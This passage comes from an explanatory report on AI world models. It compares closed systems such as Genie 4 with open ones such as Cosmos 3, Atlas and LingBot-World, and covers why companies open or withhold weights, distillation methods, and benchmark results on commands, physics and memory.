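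The first Genie's method is a partial workaround for the problem. Bruce and colleagues took videos of expert play in CoinRun, a simple platform game, and used their model to label them with inferred actions. They trained a policy to imitate those actions, then used a small set of recordings that included the real button presses to match each inferred action to a button. With as few as 200 of these expert samples, the policy did as well as one trained entirely on real actions.

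Platform games need only a few buttons, though. A robot arm has to control how far and how fast it pushes a cup, and eight inferred actions are too few to distinguish a nudge from a shove. Developers could allow more actions, but they would still need real recordings to match those actions to a particular arm. Fleet and robot logs will probably stay valuable as long as products need precise control.

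### The best weights and the fastest servers

A company's strongest model may not be the one customers use. Parker-Holder and colleagues made their Genie 2 demonstrations with a slow version of the model. For real-time play, they used a distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate the slow one, which produced worse pictures. The public can't know whether Google has a similar pair of models for Genie 4. Google DeepMind says its Genie 4 recordings show real-time sessions, which makes them a better guide to the product than the Genie 2 videos were.

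A competitor could try to copy a closed model by training on its output, but would see only the public version's filtered output, in sessions of about a minute.

Speed is hard to copy for other reasons. Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second at 720p. The first Genie generated about one per second at 160 by 90 pixels, so Genie 3 produces roughly 1,500 times as many pixels per second. It can't generate the video in advance because the frames depend on which way the user turns. It also has to take far more earlier frames into account. One minute of play is 1,440 frames, and the first Genie could use only 16. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe this difficulty and say that overcoming it took "significant technical breakthroughs", but they don't explain what those were.

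Buyers seem willing to pay a lot for this kind of expertise. In October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart for about $7 billion. The startup, valued at nearly $4 billion in May, makes the Lucy model for editing live video and the Oasis model for testing robots and self-driving software. The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026) adds that the deal was not certain, that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company commented.

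Decart also has software, called DOS, for running models efficiently. Slashdot's *Amazon In Talks To Buy AI Startup Decart For Around $7 Billion* (2026) explains that DOS helps developers adapt a model to a different processor in weeks instead of months. Decart claims it can make video "up to 4x faster" on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to Dina (2026), in *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart*. Free Press Journal's *Amazon In Talks To Buy Israeli AI Startup Decart* (2026) reports that, besides Amazon, NVIDIA had held advanced talks, and that the AI developer Anthropic considered paying up to $6 billion but walked away after examining the business.

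Amazon and NVIDIA both make chips, so they may have been more interested in the software than in Lucy or Oasis. If so, the price is a poor measure of what a world model is worth by itself, because the same software can speed up other kinds of AI. The price does suggest that a company could publish its weights and still keep a valuable advantage in how cheaply and quickly it runs them.

### A language model that watches the scene

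Gangwar says that Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's general AI models, guides Genie 4 sessions that involve complex events. Gemini divides the user's request into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and changes the remaining steps if the user asks for something unexpected. In a robotics experiment, Google DeepMind had a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, write a detailed plan for a task and pass the steps to Genie as captions while the simulation ran.

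To copy this, a competitor would need a general model that can follow live video quickly and a world model that can respond to new instructions mid-scene. It would also have to train the two to work together. Google has not explained how it did this, or how often Gemini checks the scene.

The combination also makes Genie 4 harder to test. Suppose a user asks for a robot arm that pushes a cup off a table, and the cup falls and breaks convincingly. Genie may have predicted the fall from the push, or Gemini may have written "the cup falls and breaks" and Genie may have generated video to match. Only the first would be evidence that Genie can predict the effects of a push when nobody has described them to it. A tester could find out by turning Gemini off, but Google has not announced a way to do that. Google could also change how Genie 4 behaves by replacing the Gemini model, without changing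 Genie's own weights.

### Versions made for one product

Runway announced its first family of world models, GWM-1, in December 2025. According to Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), GWM-1 builds on the company's video generator, Gen-4.5, and can produce up to two minutes of video. Runway post-trained three separate versions. One generates places to explore, another generates talking characters, and the third predicts what happens when a robot moves. The company says it hopes to merge them into one model eventually.

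Runway says the robot version had the same large-scale training as its video products, but it doesn't say how much data it used or how many parameters the model has. Anyone can use the characters through Runway's website or API. Companies have to request access to the robot version and to fine-tuning, which would adapt a model to their own machines. Runway also offers them a software kit that connects their programs to its model, but they don't get a copy of the model to inspect.

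Runway suggests that robot makers use GWM-1 to test policies before trying them on real hardware. A robot maker can then compare some of the model's predictions with its own trials. This would be much harder for an outside reviewer, who would need Runway's permission to use the model and probably the robot maker's recordings as well. Testing one of Runway's other versions would not help much, because a model that generates a believable kitchen may still be wrong about how hard a gripper has to squeeze a wet glass.

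A competitor can post-train a world model with few resources, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2, but only if it can get recordings of the robot in question.

### Test results and experienced staff

Companies also learn from tests that they don't publish. A developer can keep a private record of the prompts that got past its filters, the scenes in which objects disappeared, and the training methods that failed. It learns of more failures every day as people use its product. An outsider can repeat some of these tests on the public product, but not on the unfiltered model or on earlier versions that the company rejected.

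Staff take some of this knowledge with them when they leave. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reports that Emulate, founded by people who had worked on Genie, was in talks with the investment firms Index and Lightspeed. Investors would hardly consider putting $700 million into a new company unless they thought its founders knew things that others didn't. The founders presumably can't take Google's weights or data, so they will have to train their own model. Methods may therefore stay secret for a shorter time than data.

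### Secret products and secret methods

In *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (September 2026), TechCrunch reported that AMI Labs declined to discuss its products with it and that a company supplying training data did not know how its customers were using the data.

Companies keep different things secret. AMI Labs said little about what it planned to sell, but researchers connected with it have published their method in *LeWorldModel*. Google lets subscribers try Genie 4 but has not published the method behind it.

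AMI Labs' silence is weak evidence that it is hiding anything important. Companies often keep a product secret until they start selling it, and a young company may not have decided what to sell. Secrecy matters more if a company is already using a world model inside another product, such as a delivery robot, because regulators and researchers might not know there is a model to test.

If a company keeps secret how it built a world model, outside safety reviewers can test the product but will struggle to explain its failures, which could come from the training videos, the compression of the frames or any distillation. The company can keep this information secret for as long as the product exists.

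A data supplier that has filmed people cooking at home would know that its recordings include few children or wheelchair users. If it doesn't know that a customer is using the recordings to train a home robot, it can't warn the customer about the gap or tell the people it filmed what their recordings are for.

### Safety, cost or competition?

A company has good reasons to keep a model like Genie 4 on its own servers. The model can generate realistic people who speak and react, which could help someone deceive others. Google can block a prompt, add a watermark, suspend a user or fix a weak filter for everyone at once. It would lose most of this control if people could download the weights, as they can with Cosmos 3. No company can take back weights that people have already copied.

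Cost is another reason to limit access. The model has to generate frames for as long as someone is playing, so restricting access and session length saves computing power. Companies also withhold models because of competition. If competitors could use a model for free, the company that paid to collect the data and train it might not recover the money, and might not make the investment in the first place.

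A company can impose the same limit for different reasons, and users can't tell which one applies from the limit itself. Rivas and colleagues list the 60-second limit on Genie 3 as a known limitation without explaining it. Google may have wanted to save money, to end the session before the scene became inconsistent, or to give people less time to produce something harmful.

Outsiders can partly infer a company's motives from what it withholds. Fear of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a model's weights, a fair reason to withhold the details of a filter, and a poor reason to withhold how many hours of video the model was trained on. In 2024 Google DeepMind withheld the first Genie's weights and data but published its method and size, which fits a concern about safety, or perhaps about the rights of those who owned the games in the training videos. By Genie 3, it had stopped publishing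 the method and size too. Competition probably explains much of this change, although Google has not said so.

A defender of Google could reasonably argue for keeping the architecture and training data secret, because small details add up and a full description would help someone build a similar model without safeguards. That argument doesn't apply to a summary of test results, because Google could report how often Genie 4's guardrails failed without explaining how to get past them or build the model.

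## Why do companies give world models away?

A company can profit from giving a world model away if it sells something people need to use it. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips, and a robot maker that downloads a free world model still has to buy or rent chips to run it. Companies also publish models to speed up research, attract staff or compete with developers in another country, and some researchers believe science should be open. Any of these motives can weaken, so a reviewer who has today's weights can't count on getting the next version.

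### How a free model can sell chips

Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied this idea to the computer industry in *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 essay on his blog Joel on Software. Cheaper flights to Miami bring more guests to its hotels, and Netscape gave away its web browser in the 1990s to sell more server software. Spolsky advised companies to commoditise their complements, so that competition pushes the price of those complements as low as possible. According to *Laws of Tech*, Spolsky was probably influenced by *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

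Here is an invented example. Every buyer needs one chip, at price c, and one world model, at price m. The number of buyers falls as the combined price rises:

buyers = 100 − (c + m)

Each chip costs 20 to make, so the chipmaker's profit is:

profit = (c − 20)(100 − c − m)

If another firm charges 20 for the model, the chipmaker's profit is (c − 20)(80 − c), where c is the chip price. This profit is zero at a price of 20, where the chipmaker earns nothing on each sale, and at 80, where nobody buys. The best price is halfway between, at 50. If the model is free, the profit is (c − 20)(100 − c), and the best price is 60.

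| | Model costs 20 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip price | 50 | 60 |
| Combined price | 70 | 60 |
| Chips sold | 30 | 40 |
| Chipmaker's profit | 900 | 1,600 |

The chipmaker earns 700 more when the model is free, so it profits from developing a model and giving it away if doing so costs less than 700. Buyers also gain, because the combined price falls even though the chip costs more. The firm that used to sell the model loses the 600 it had been taking in.

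The example does not explain why a chipmaker would publish the weights. A chipmaker that owned the model could charge 20 for it and 40 for the chip, reach the same 40 buyers and earn the same 1,600. Google designs its own AI chips and charges for access to Genie 4, so designing chips doesn't by itself lead a company to open its models. A chipmaker must have another reason to give customers the weights, such as their need to adapt the model.

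The gain also depends on the company's share of the chip market. If the free model runs equally well on every brand, a company with a tenth of the market gets only a tenth of the benefit. At the same prices, its profit would rise from 90 to 160, so it could spend no more than 70 on the model. Spolsky criticises Sun Microsystems for a related mistake. Sun sold computers but promoted the Java language, which let programs run on any company's machines and so made Sun's own easier to replace.

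### NVIDIA's reasons for opening Cosmos

NVIDIA says it opened Cosmos because customers need the weights to adapt it to their own robots. That is a good reason, and it also fits NVIDIA's interest in selling hardware. In the same post, NVIDIA says Cosmos 3 Edge runs on its RTX graphics cards, its DGX systems and its Jetson computers, which go inside robots. The company that makes the cup-pushing arm might rent NVIDIA chips to post-train Cosmos, use more of them to generate practice scenes, and put a Jetson in every arm it sells.

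NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial case in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released a cheap and capable language model called Kimi K3, and Huang argued that American companies should be free to use such models. "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers," he said (Fortune, 2026).

Investors were less sure than Huang. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 helped cause a sell-off in NVIDIA and other chip stocks, because cheaper and more efficient models might reduce the need for hardware. In the invented example, this could happen if the model is free, the chip price stays at 60, and the model becomes efficient enough for each buyer to need only half a chip. The cost per buyer falls to 30 and the number of buyers rises from 40 to 70, but they need only 35 chips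 in total, five fewer than before. Huang is right only if use grows faster than the computing needed per user falls. That is plausible for world models, because a company can always generate more practice scenes, but it isn't guaranteed.

Open models may also help NVIDIA by informing its hardware design, according to DIGITIMES. A company that trains its own world models learns early what the next generation of chips will have to do well. DIGITIMES also suggests that models tuned for NVIDIA's chips could strengthen its hold on the market.

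NVIDIA also benefits when other developers give models away. In September 2026 it agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need NVIDIA's chips. The promise fits NVIDIA's commercial interest, because the company sells most of the chips and so gains from nearly any popular free model. But the deal would also put NVIDIA in charge of the site where many people download its competitors' models.

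Spolsky's essay gives a reason to doubt that NVIDIA can commoditise world models completely. Spolsky argues that hardware companies find it very hard to make software interchangeable, because switching from a familiar program takes effort, even when the new one is free. A robot maker that has post-trained Cosmos on its own recordings would have to repeat the post-training and the safety tests if it switched to a different model. NVIDIA may not mind, as long as the model that customers are reluctant to leave runs on its chips.

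### World Labs before the sale

AMD's purchase of World Labs is a useful test of the complement theory because it moved the same team and model from a start-up to a chipmaker.

The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in 2024. Li is best known for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that helped make modern image recognition possible. World Labs started working with AMD in 2025 to train and run its models on AMD's chips. According to *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026), World Labs raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in February 2026 from investors that included AMD and NVIDIA.

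World Labs introduced its new model in the blog post *Atlas* on 1 September 2026. Atlas generates views of a scene from any camera position and can produce up to a minute of video. It can also reconstruct a real place, usually from as few as two or three photographs, and invents whatever the photographs do not show. As an example, Deutscher says a developer could train a robot in a virtual copy of a warehouse.

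World Labs launched Atlas without a technical paper, code or weights. The launch post named the general type of network and invited people to request early access. This made sense for an independent start-up, which had no chips to sell and needed to earn money from its models.

### Atlas under AMD

On 28 September, four weeks after the launch, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. That day World Labs (2026) announced that the two companies were committed to an open AI ecosystem with "widely accessible open models". In November World Labs made Atlas available through its web apps and an API. AMD completed the purchase the same month (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026).

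The team published its method in a technical report on 8 December, but Atlas is a closed model for now. In the accompanying post, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the team said it planned to release the code and weights in early 2027. The sentence announcing this plan doesn't specify a licence, an exact date, or whether the release would include Frameboy, the real-time version of Atlas that World Labs showed in November.

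The method is informative all the same. Atlas has 14 billion parameters and produces one frame at a time by removing noise. If xᵢ is the frame it has to produce, kᵢ the position and angle of the camera, and tᵢ the time, the model samples from:

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, kᵢ, tᵢ)

The earlier frames can be real photographs or frames that Atlas generated. Atlas has to invent most of the scene when it has only one photograph, but with many it has little left to invent and the task is reconstruction. One network can therefore both reconstruct scenes and invent them, which researchers had usually treated as separate jobs.

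World Labs also describes how it dealt with two difficulties. The first is that a single photograph does not show whether a cup is small and close or large and far away, so Atlas uses what the team calls scale anchors to settle the size of the scene. The second is a mismatch between training and use. Some earlier methods trained a model to clean up each frame using other noisy frames, but in use the earlier frames are already finished. World Labs therefore trains Atlas with clean copies of the earlier frames.

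A reviewer can also learn from the report what Atlas isn't built to do. Its inputs are text, images, depth maps, camera positions and times. In the example of the cup-pushing arm, Atlas can show the table from behind, but it doesn't take the arm's push as an input. Under Hou and colleagues' strict definition, it would need further training to count as a world model for that arm.

### Did the sale open Atlas?

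The sequence fits the complement theory well. World Labs kept its model closed while it was independent and the model was its product. It began to promise open models after it agreed to join AMD, which sells chips. World Labs links the planned release to AMD in its December post, mentioning both in the same paragraph.

But this is one case, and it has other explanations. Research teams often publish a paper some months after a product, and nobody can know what an independent World Labs would have done in 2027. By then the company may have a stronger model and would lose little by giving Atlas away.

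Complements alone make it harder to explain the price. AMD is a distant second to NVIDIA in AI chips, so much of the benefit of a free model that ran on any chip would go to NVIDIA. AMD can increase its share of that benefit by making Atlas run especially well on its own hardware. *Investing in World Labs*, published by AMD, describes how the company was already working on this before the purchase. Even so, $8.2 billion is a lot to pay for the extra chips that one free model might sell.

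AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, stressed other reasons in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer's AI start-up World Labs* (2026), including the team's talent and the value of understanding AI "end to end" when designing systems. AMD paid roughly $117 million for each of World Labs' approximately 70 employees. AMD also wants to offer data centre customers a complete package of chips, software and models, as NVIDIA does. Because AMD was worth about $1 trillion and paid in shares, the purchase cost its shareholders less than 1% of the company.

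World Labs had its own reason to sell. Li said the start-up's need for computing power had grown with its ambitions. A chipmaker can supply computing power more cheaply than a start-up can buy it.

Su said customers will have "both open as well as proprietary models". AMD expects to contribute more, but it has not promised to open everything. This mixture is consistent with complement economics, because a chipmaker can give away a model that helps sell chips and charge for a better one.

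### Research, staff and a product to license

AMI Labs has no chips to sell, but it also promises openness. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes the company's plan to publish research and contribute to open-source tools while developing products it can license. The company has named healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation as its first markets. In early 2026, its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, expected to need about a year to produce something usable.

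Researchers build their reputations on papers, so a company that lets them publish probably finds it easier to hire. Outsiders may also test or improve the published work for free, as *LeWAM* did with *LeWorldModel*.

A company can get most of these benefits by publishing methods and small research models, without giving away the version it trains for a hospital or a factory. AMI Labs has already promised Nabla, the health technology company that LeBrun previously ran, preferential access to its future technology in return for supporting his move. That preference would be worth little if AMI Labs published the same technology for everyone. This suggests that AMI Labs will keep at least some of its product models closed, or release them late.

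LeCun also has a reason beyond business. Becher reports that he sees open source as essential to research and to countries that do not want to depend on foreign technology. This seems sincere, since LeCun argued for open research for years at Meta. Still, outsiders can't easily separate belief from self-interest while both are reasons to publish. They would learn more from a case in which publishing clearly cost AMI Labs money.

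MBZUAI more clearly has a motive other than sales. It is a university, so it does not need PAN 2 to help sell chips or subscriptions, but the release could serve Abu Dhabi's interest in being known for AI.

### Competition between countries

In July 2026 NVIDIA and more than 200 other organisations signed an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Huang co-wrote. According to NVIDIA's summary, the letter's argument is that a country leads in AI when an open ecosystem reaches every sector, not when one company has the best model.

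People who make such arguments worry that developers around the world will build on Chinese models if American ones are not available. Gizmodo describes free models as part of China's strategy for gaining influence over the global AI industry. The Chinese government also hopes to replace NVIDIA's chips with domestic ones. A widely adopted foreign model could therefore become a reason to buy foreign chips, so for NVIDIA the national argument and the commercial one are hard to separate.

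National divisions are less clear among world models. NVIDIA built the larger versions of Cosmos 3 on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so America's most prominent open world model depends partly on an open Chinese model. Tencent's licence for HunyuanWorld 1.0 excludes some territories, which is an odd choice if the purpose of the release was to win influence abroad. Tencent may have been more concerned about legal risk.

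### Meta reversed course within months

Meta's language models are the best recent test of how long a company stays committed to openness. Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023 and became the largest American company to release the weights of advanced models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the Muse family would include open models later. Axios' *Scoop*, published shortly before the launch, reported that Meta planned to keep some of its largest new models proprietary.

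In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that run on a laptop. Meta trained them to imitate the larger, closed Muse Spark. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

Meta kept that promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms it is the model Meta had promised. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

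The new release is only a partial return to open source. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but apparently not all, use the model for free. Meta also gave the open version extra safety training, so it may not behave exactly like the model in Meta's products.

Meta's business model partly explains why it changed its mind. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which can pay for models that it gives away or sells cheaply. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that companies that depend on model sales lack this advantage. Cheap AI also hurts those rivals. But Meta had the same advertising business in April, when it chose to close Muse Spark, so advertising explains why Meta can afford to be open but not why it changed course.

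Nolan suggests that Meta may have returned to openness to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A company has less to lose by giving away a model that isn't the best. But being behind was evidently not enough to make Meta publish Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* reports that when Meta closed the model, it already trailed in coding and in tasks an AI agent must do independently.

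Competition with China fits the timing better. Kimi K3 appeared in July, and in an August essay Zuckerberg argued that America should answer Chinese open models with better ones of its own. But he also asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers, so he may have emphasised the reason most likely to persuade politicians.

These events show that a large company can close its best model and open a successor within about six months, while its main business stays the same. They are weaker evidence about world models. Language models already earn large sums from subscriptions and business customers, which gives companies a strong reason to close them. World models for robots have a smaller market so far, and customers often need the weights to adapt them, so companies probably have less reason to close them today. That reason will grow if the models start to earn more. Meta's own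 world model, V-JEPA 2, was available throughout, so Meta's decisions about Muse did not apply to everything it had published.

### What would end each kind of openness?

A chipmaker should stop giving models away when developing them costs more than the extra chip sales bring in. In the worked example, those sales bring in 700, so a free model that costs 800 to develop would lose money unless the market had also grown. With ten times as many buyers at every price, the gain would be 7,000. NVIDIA can therefore keep paying for larger free models as long as demand for its chips grows at least as fast as its development costs.

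NVIDIA could also stop releasing Cosmos openly if several other developers gave away world models that were just as good, because it would then sell the same chips without paying for its own model. If NVIDIA succeeded in making world models a commodity, it would have less reason to publish them. A reviewer might not lose much, because other open models would be available, but a robot maker that had built on Cosmos could be left with an outdated version.

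Companies that share their work to help with research and hiring would probably stop earlier, when a method becomes valuable enough to sell. Google DeepMind, for example, published much less about Genie's methods once Genie could become a product. AMI Labs will face the same choice when its first products are ready. It could keep publishing papers and small models for years without releasing the weights its customers use.

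If a company publishes to compete with another country, its decision depends on what happens there. Axios reports that Alibaba has already kept its most powerful new Qwen models closed. If other Chinese developers do the same, American companies will have less reason to respond with free models. A government could also restrict open weights if it decides they help its rivals more than its own companies. Alibaba's decision could also affect Cosmos more directly. NVIDIA can keep using the Qwen weights it has, but for a stronger base it would need to find another open model or train its own, as it did for Cosmos 3 Edge.

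A company's commitment to open science depends on who runs it. LeCun left Meta after disagreeing with its direction, and LeBrun, not LeCun, runs AMI Labs from day to day. Investors will also want a return. A licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets people keep using models already released under it, but does not oblige the company to release more.

A company can open some of its models and keep others closed. Meta released small models first, Alibaba held back only its strongest ones, and Su expects AMD to offer both open and closed models. A world-model developer could likewise publish a general model for researchers and robot makers and sell access to a better one.

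## How close are open world models to closed ones?

The best open world models match or beat Google's Genie 3 at following movement commands and at picture quality. They are clearly behind at making walls solid and at keeping an on-screen character under the user's control, and most of them keep a place consistent for less time. The evidence comes mainly from two 2026 benchmarks, which tested Genie 3 but not Genie 4.

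LingBot-World, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, is a good example of how open developers caught up, because Ant published most of the steps.

### How Ant turned a video generator into a world model

Ant's robotics company, Robbyant, released the first LingBot-World in January 2026, five months after Google DeepMind announced Genie 3. According to its technical report, *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), the team started from Wan2.2, Alibaba's open model for turning a picture into a short video. Wan2.2 could generate realistic textures and movement, but its clips were short and users could not steer them.

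Robbyant first trained the model on longer videos, increasing their length from five seconds to a minute. It then added small layers that take in key presses and camera movements, and trained only those layers. Recordings with actions are scarce, and retraining the whole network on them could have damaged the picture quality inherited from Wan2.2.

The training video came from three sources:

- ordinary footage of people, animals and vehicles moving around;
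- video games, recorded together with the player's key presses and the camera's position;
- scenes made in Unreal Engine, a program for building games, which records the camera's exact path.

For ordinary footage, Robbyant used software to estimate the camera's path from the images. It also wrote some captions that describe the scene but leave out movement, so the model would learn movement from the controls and not from the text. Because the camera moves forward in most footage, the team also recorded players walking backwards and returning to places they had visited.

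Games can supply plenty of action recordings for a model that people explore, but not for one that predicts a particular robot's movements. Robbyant does not disclose how many hours of video it used.

### Generating video from the past alone

At this stage LingBot-World could produce a minute of controllable video, but not live. Like many video generators, it was bidirectional, meaning it worked on all the frames of a clip together, so frame 10 could depend on frame 50. This is impossible in a live session because the user has not yet chosen the action for frame 50 when frame 10 is generated.

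A causal model predicts each frame only from the earlier frames and the user's commands so far. In practice, LingBot-World generates a short group of frames at a time. Frames in the same group can influence one another, but no group depends on a later one. The model can save time by storing and reusing its calculations for finished groups.

Robbyant made the first version of LingBot-World causal only at the end of training. Version 2.0, released in July 2026, was causal from pretraining onwards. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the history of earlier frames grew longer, the model relied too heavily on it and learned less about predicting new frames, so the pictures got worse. Mixing in some bidirectional training reduced this problem.

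### Training a fast student from a slow teacher

A causal model can still be too slow for live use, because it removes noise from each frame in many small steps. Distillation trains a second model (the student) to produce similar results to the first (the teacher) in a few steps. A hypothetical student that took four steps instead of the teacher's 40 would be about ten times as fast.

Gao and colleagues combined two kinds of distillation. The first, consistency distillation, minimises:

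d(G(x(σ)), G′(x(σ − Δ)))

As in the account of Cosmos 3, x(σ) is a frame with noise level σ. The teacher removes a little noise to produce x(σ − Δ). G is the student's prediction of the finished frame, G′ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the student, and d measures the difference between them. Training pushes the student to make the same prediction from x(σ) and x(σ − Δ). When little noise remains, the finished frame is easy to predict. Repeating the comparison at every noise level gradually teaches the student to predict it from heavy noise too.

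The second method, distribution matching, deals with errors that build up during a session. The student generates a long video from its own earlier frames. One network then estimates how to make this video more like real footage, and another estimates how to make it more like the student's usual output. The difference between the two estimates is used to correct the student. Because the student trains on its own imperfect frames, it learns to recover from mistakes it would otherwise make worse.

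Two benchmarks give a rough idea of how much time distillation saves. *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu et al., 2026) reports that the first LingBot-World, probably the slow model, needed 269 seconds of computing for each second of video. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui et al., 2026) reports about nine seconds for the fast version. The second test used different graphics cards and smaller pictures, so distillation does not account for the whole difference.

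Robbyant found that the first version's distilled student produced worse video than its teacher and could repeat the teacher's mistakes. The team therefore added a network trained to distinguish real video from generated video, and trained the student to produce video that this network would classify as real.

In September 2026 Ant released a 1.3-billion-parameter version of LingBot-World 2.0, meant to run on a single consumer graphics card, along with its teacher model and the pretrained base model. Outsiders can therefore check whether distillation introduced an error or the error was already there, which nobody outside Google can do with Genie.

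### How fast is LingBot-World in practice?

Ant's published figures caught up with Genie 3's in less than a year:

| | Genie 3 | LingBot-World 1 | LingBot-World 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Picture size in live use | 720p | 480p | 720p |
| Frames per second | 24 | 16 | 60 |
| Longest stable video, according to the developer | A few minutes | 10 minutes | Over an hour |
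| Hardware for live use | Not disclosed | One server with data-centre graphics cards | Several graphics cards for the 14-billion-parameter model, one for the small model |

The figure of 60 frames per second overstates the world model's own speed, because a separate program enlarges the model's frames and inserts extra ones between them. Gao and colleagues do not say how many of the 60 frames come from the world model.

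Xu and colleagues ran the fast 14-billion-parameter model at 480p on a single NVIDIA H20, a data-centre chip. It produced 1.75 frames per second, about a ninth of the 16 needed for live play. None of the ten open models they timed ran fast enough for live play on that chip. Anyone can download LingBot-World, but offering a service like Genie also requires several graphics cards and software to divide the work between them.

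The hour-long session is also weak evidence of memory. Gao and colleagues show frames from one session and report no visible loss of quality. But they acknowledge that when a user returns to a place after a long time, the model usually generates it anew instead of reproducing what was there before. A house may therefore look different an hour later, even if the image is just as sharp.

LingBot-World 2.0 comes with a language model that monitors the scene and proposes events, much as Gemini does for Genie 4. Ant described this design three months before Google announced Genie 4. Ant also released the software, so a tester can switch the language model off and see what the world model predicts by itself.

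Gao and colleagues compare LingBot-World 2.0 with Genie 3 and with Happy Oyster, a closed world model from Alibaba, using only sample pictures and broad ratings such as "medium" and "high". Developers choose their own sample pictures, so independent scores are better evidence.

### WorldRoamBench

Xu and colleagues first published WorldRoamBench in June 2026 and later added LingBot-World 2.0. They tested Genie 3, Happy Oyster and ten open models on 1,006 cases, of which 648 test following commands, 211 test memory and 147 test physics. In each case, the model receives a starting picture and a series of key presses lasting 10 to 60 seconds.

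The overall score is the average of four scores out of 100:

- **Commands:** Software estimates the camera's movement from the video, works out which keys would have produced it, and compares them with the keys pressed. It also checks the shape of the path.
- **Picture quality:** Automated tools rate sharpness and visual appeal, and the score falls if quality drops during the session.
- **Physics:** The user walks into walls, off ledges or past mirrors, and the test checks whether the result is plausible.
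- **Memory:** The user leaves a place and comes back, and the test compares the two views of it.

The memory test can't simply compare the first and last pictures, because a model that turns slightly too far will return to a different viewpoint. Xu and colleagues instead turn the outward and return journeys into two clouds of points in three-dimensional space, and calculate:

retention = min(1, σ / δ)

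In this formula, δ is the average distance from a point in the outward cloud to the nearest point in the return cloud. The term σ is the same distance between two random halves of the outward cloud, so it is the smallest difference the method can detect. If δ is twice σ, retention is 0.5. A second score works in the opposite direction and falls when the model adds objects that were not there. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

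These are the results when the user sees through the character's eyes:

| | Genie 3 (closed) | Happy Oyster (closed) | LingBot-World 2.0 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 70.3 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 69.6 (Lyra 2.0) |
| Commands | 76.3 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 91.3 (Matrix-Game 3.0) |
| Picture quality | 66.2 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 74.4 (SANA-WM-AR) |
| Physics | 66.7 | 61.4 | 43.5 | 51.5 (Lyra 2.0) |
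| Memory | 72.1 | 58.0 | 52.8 | 66.5 (Lyra 2.0) |

NVIDIA made Lyra 2.0 and SANA-WM-AR, and the Chinese company Skywork made Matrix-Game. Lyra 2.0 nearly ties with Genie 3 overall, but only because it follows commands better and has better picture quality, which offsets its weaker physics and memory.

Genie 3 scores low on following commands because it often turns the camera when the user presses the key to step sideways. Happy Oyster sometimes generates an obstacle, and the character walks into it, gets stuck and stops responding to commands. Stopping at an obstacle is physically correct, but it lowers the score for commands. The open models therefore lead on this score partly because their characters move through things that should have stopped them.

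### Walls that stop people

The largest gap is in mechanics, the part of the physics score that covers collisions, passing through objects, deformation and gravity. In first-person view, Genie 3 scored 61.5 and Happy Oyster 45.5, while every open model scored below 8.

Differences in how the models are controlled may explain some of this gap. Genie 3 and Happy Oyster accept key presses directly, but for most of the open models Xu and colleagues had to convert the key presses into camera positions. If those positions lead through a wall, the model can stop at the wall only by deviating from them. This can't explain the whole gap, because Matrix-Game 2.0 also accepts key presses directly and scored zero.

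The open models did better in third-person view, where the character is visible, but LingBot-World 2.0 still scored 41.0 for mechanics in that view, against 70.7 for Genie 3. In Genie 3's first-person view, users passed through walls less often if they seemed to be holding something, such as a cup or a weapon. Xu and colleagues suspect that even the best models rely partly on visual patterns in their training data and have not fully learned the physics.

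Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, an AI model that interprets images, made many of the physics judgements. To check it, 20 people labelled 100 of the mechanics videos. Qwen's judgements matched the majority's on 73% of them. The team had used the same videos to improve Qwen's instructions, so its accuracy on new videos may be lower. Errors at that rate could easily reverse a difference of a few points, but probably not one of more than 50.

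### Visible characters and longer sessions

In third-person view, Happy Oyster scored 70.7 overall, Genie 3 scored 61.9 and the best open model, LingBot-World 2.0, scored 38.3. Xu and colleagues calculated these scores by multiplying each model's average by the share of cases in which software could follow the character without a break. That share was 96% for Happy Oyster, 84% for Genie 3 and 54% for LingBot-World 2.0.

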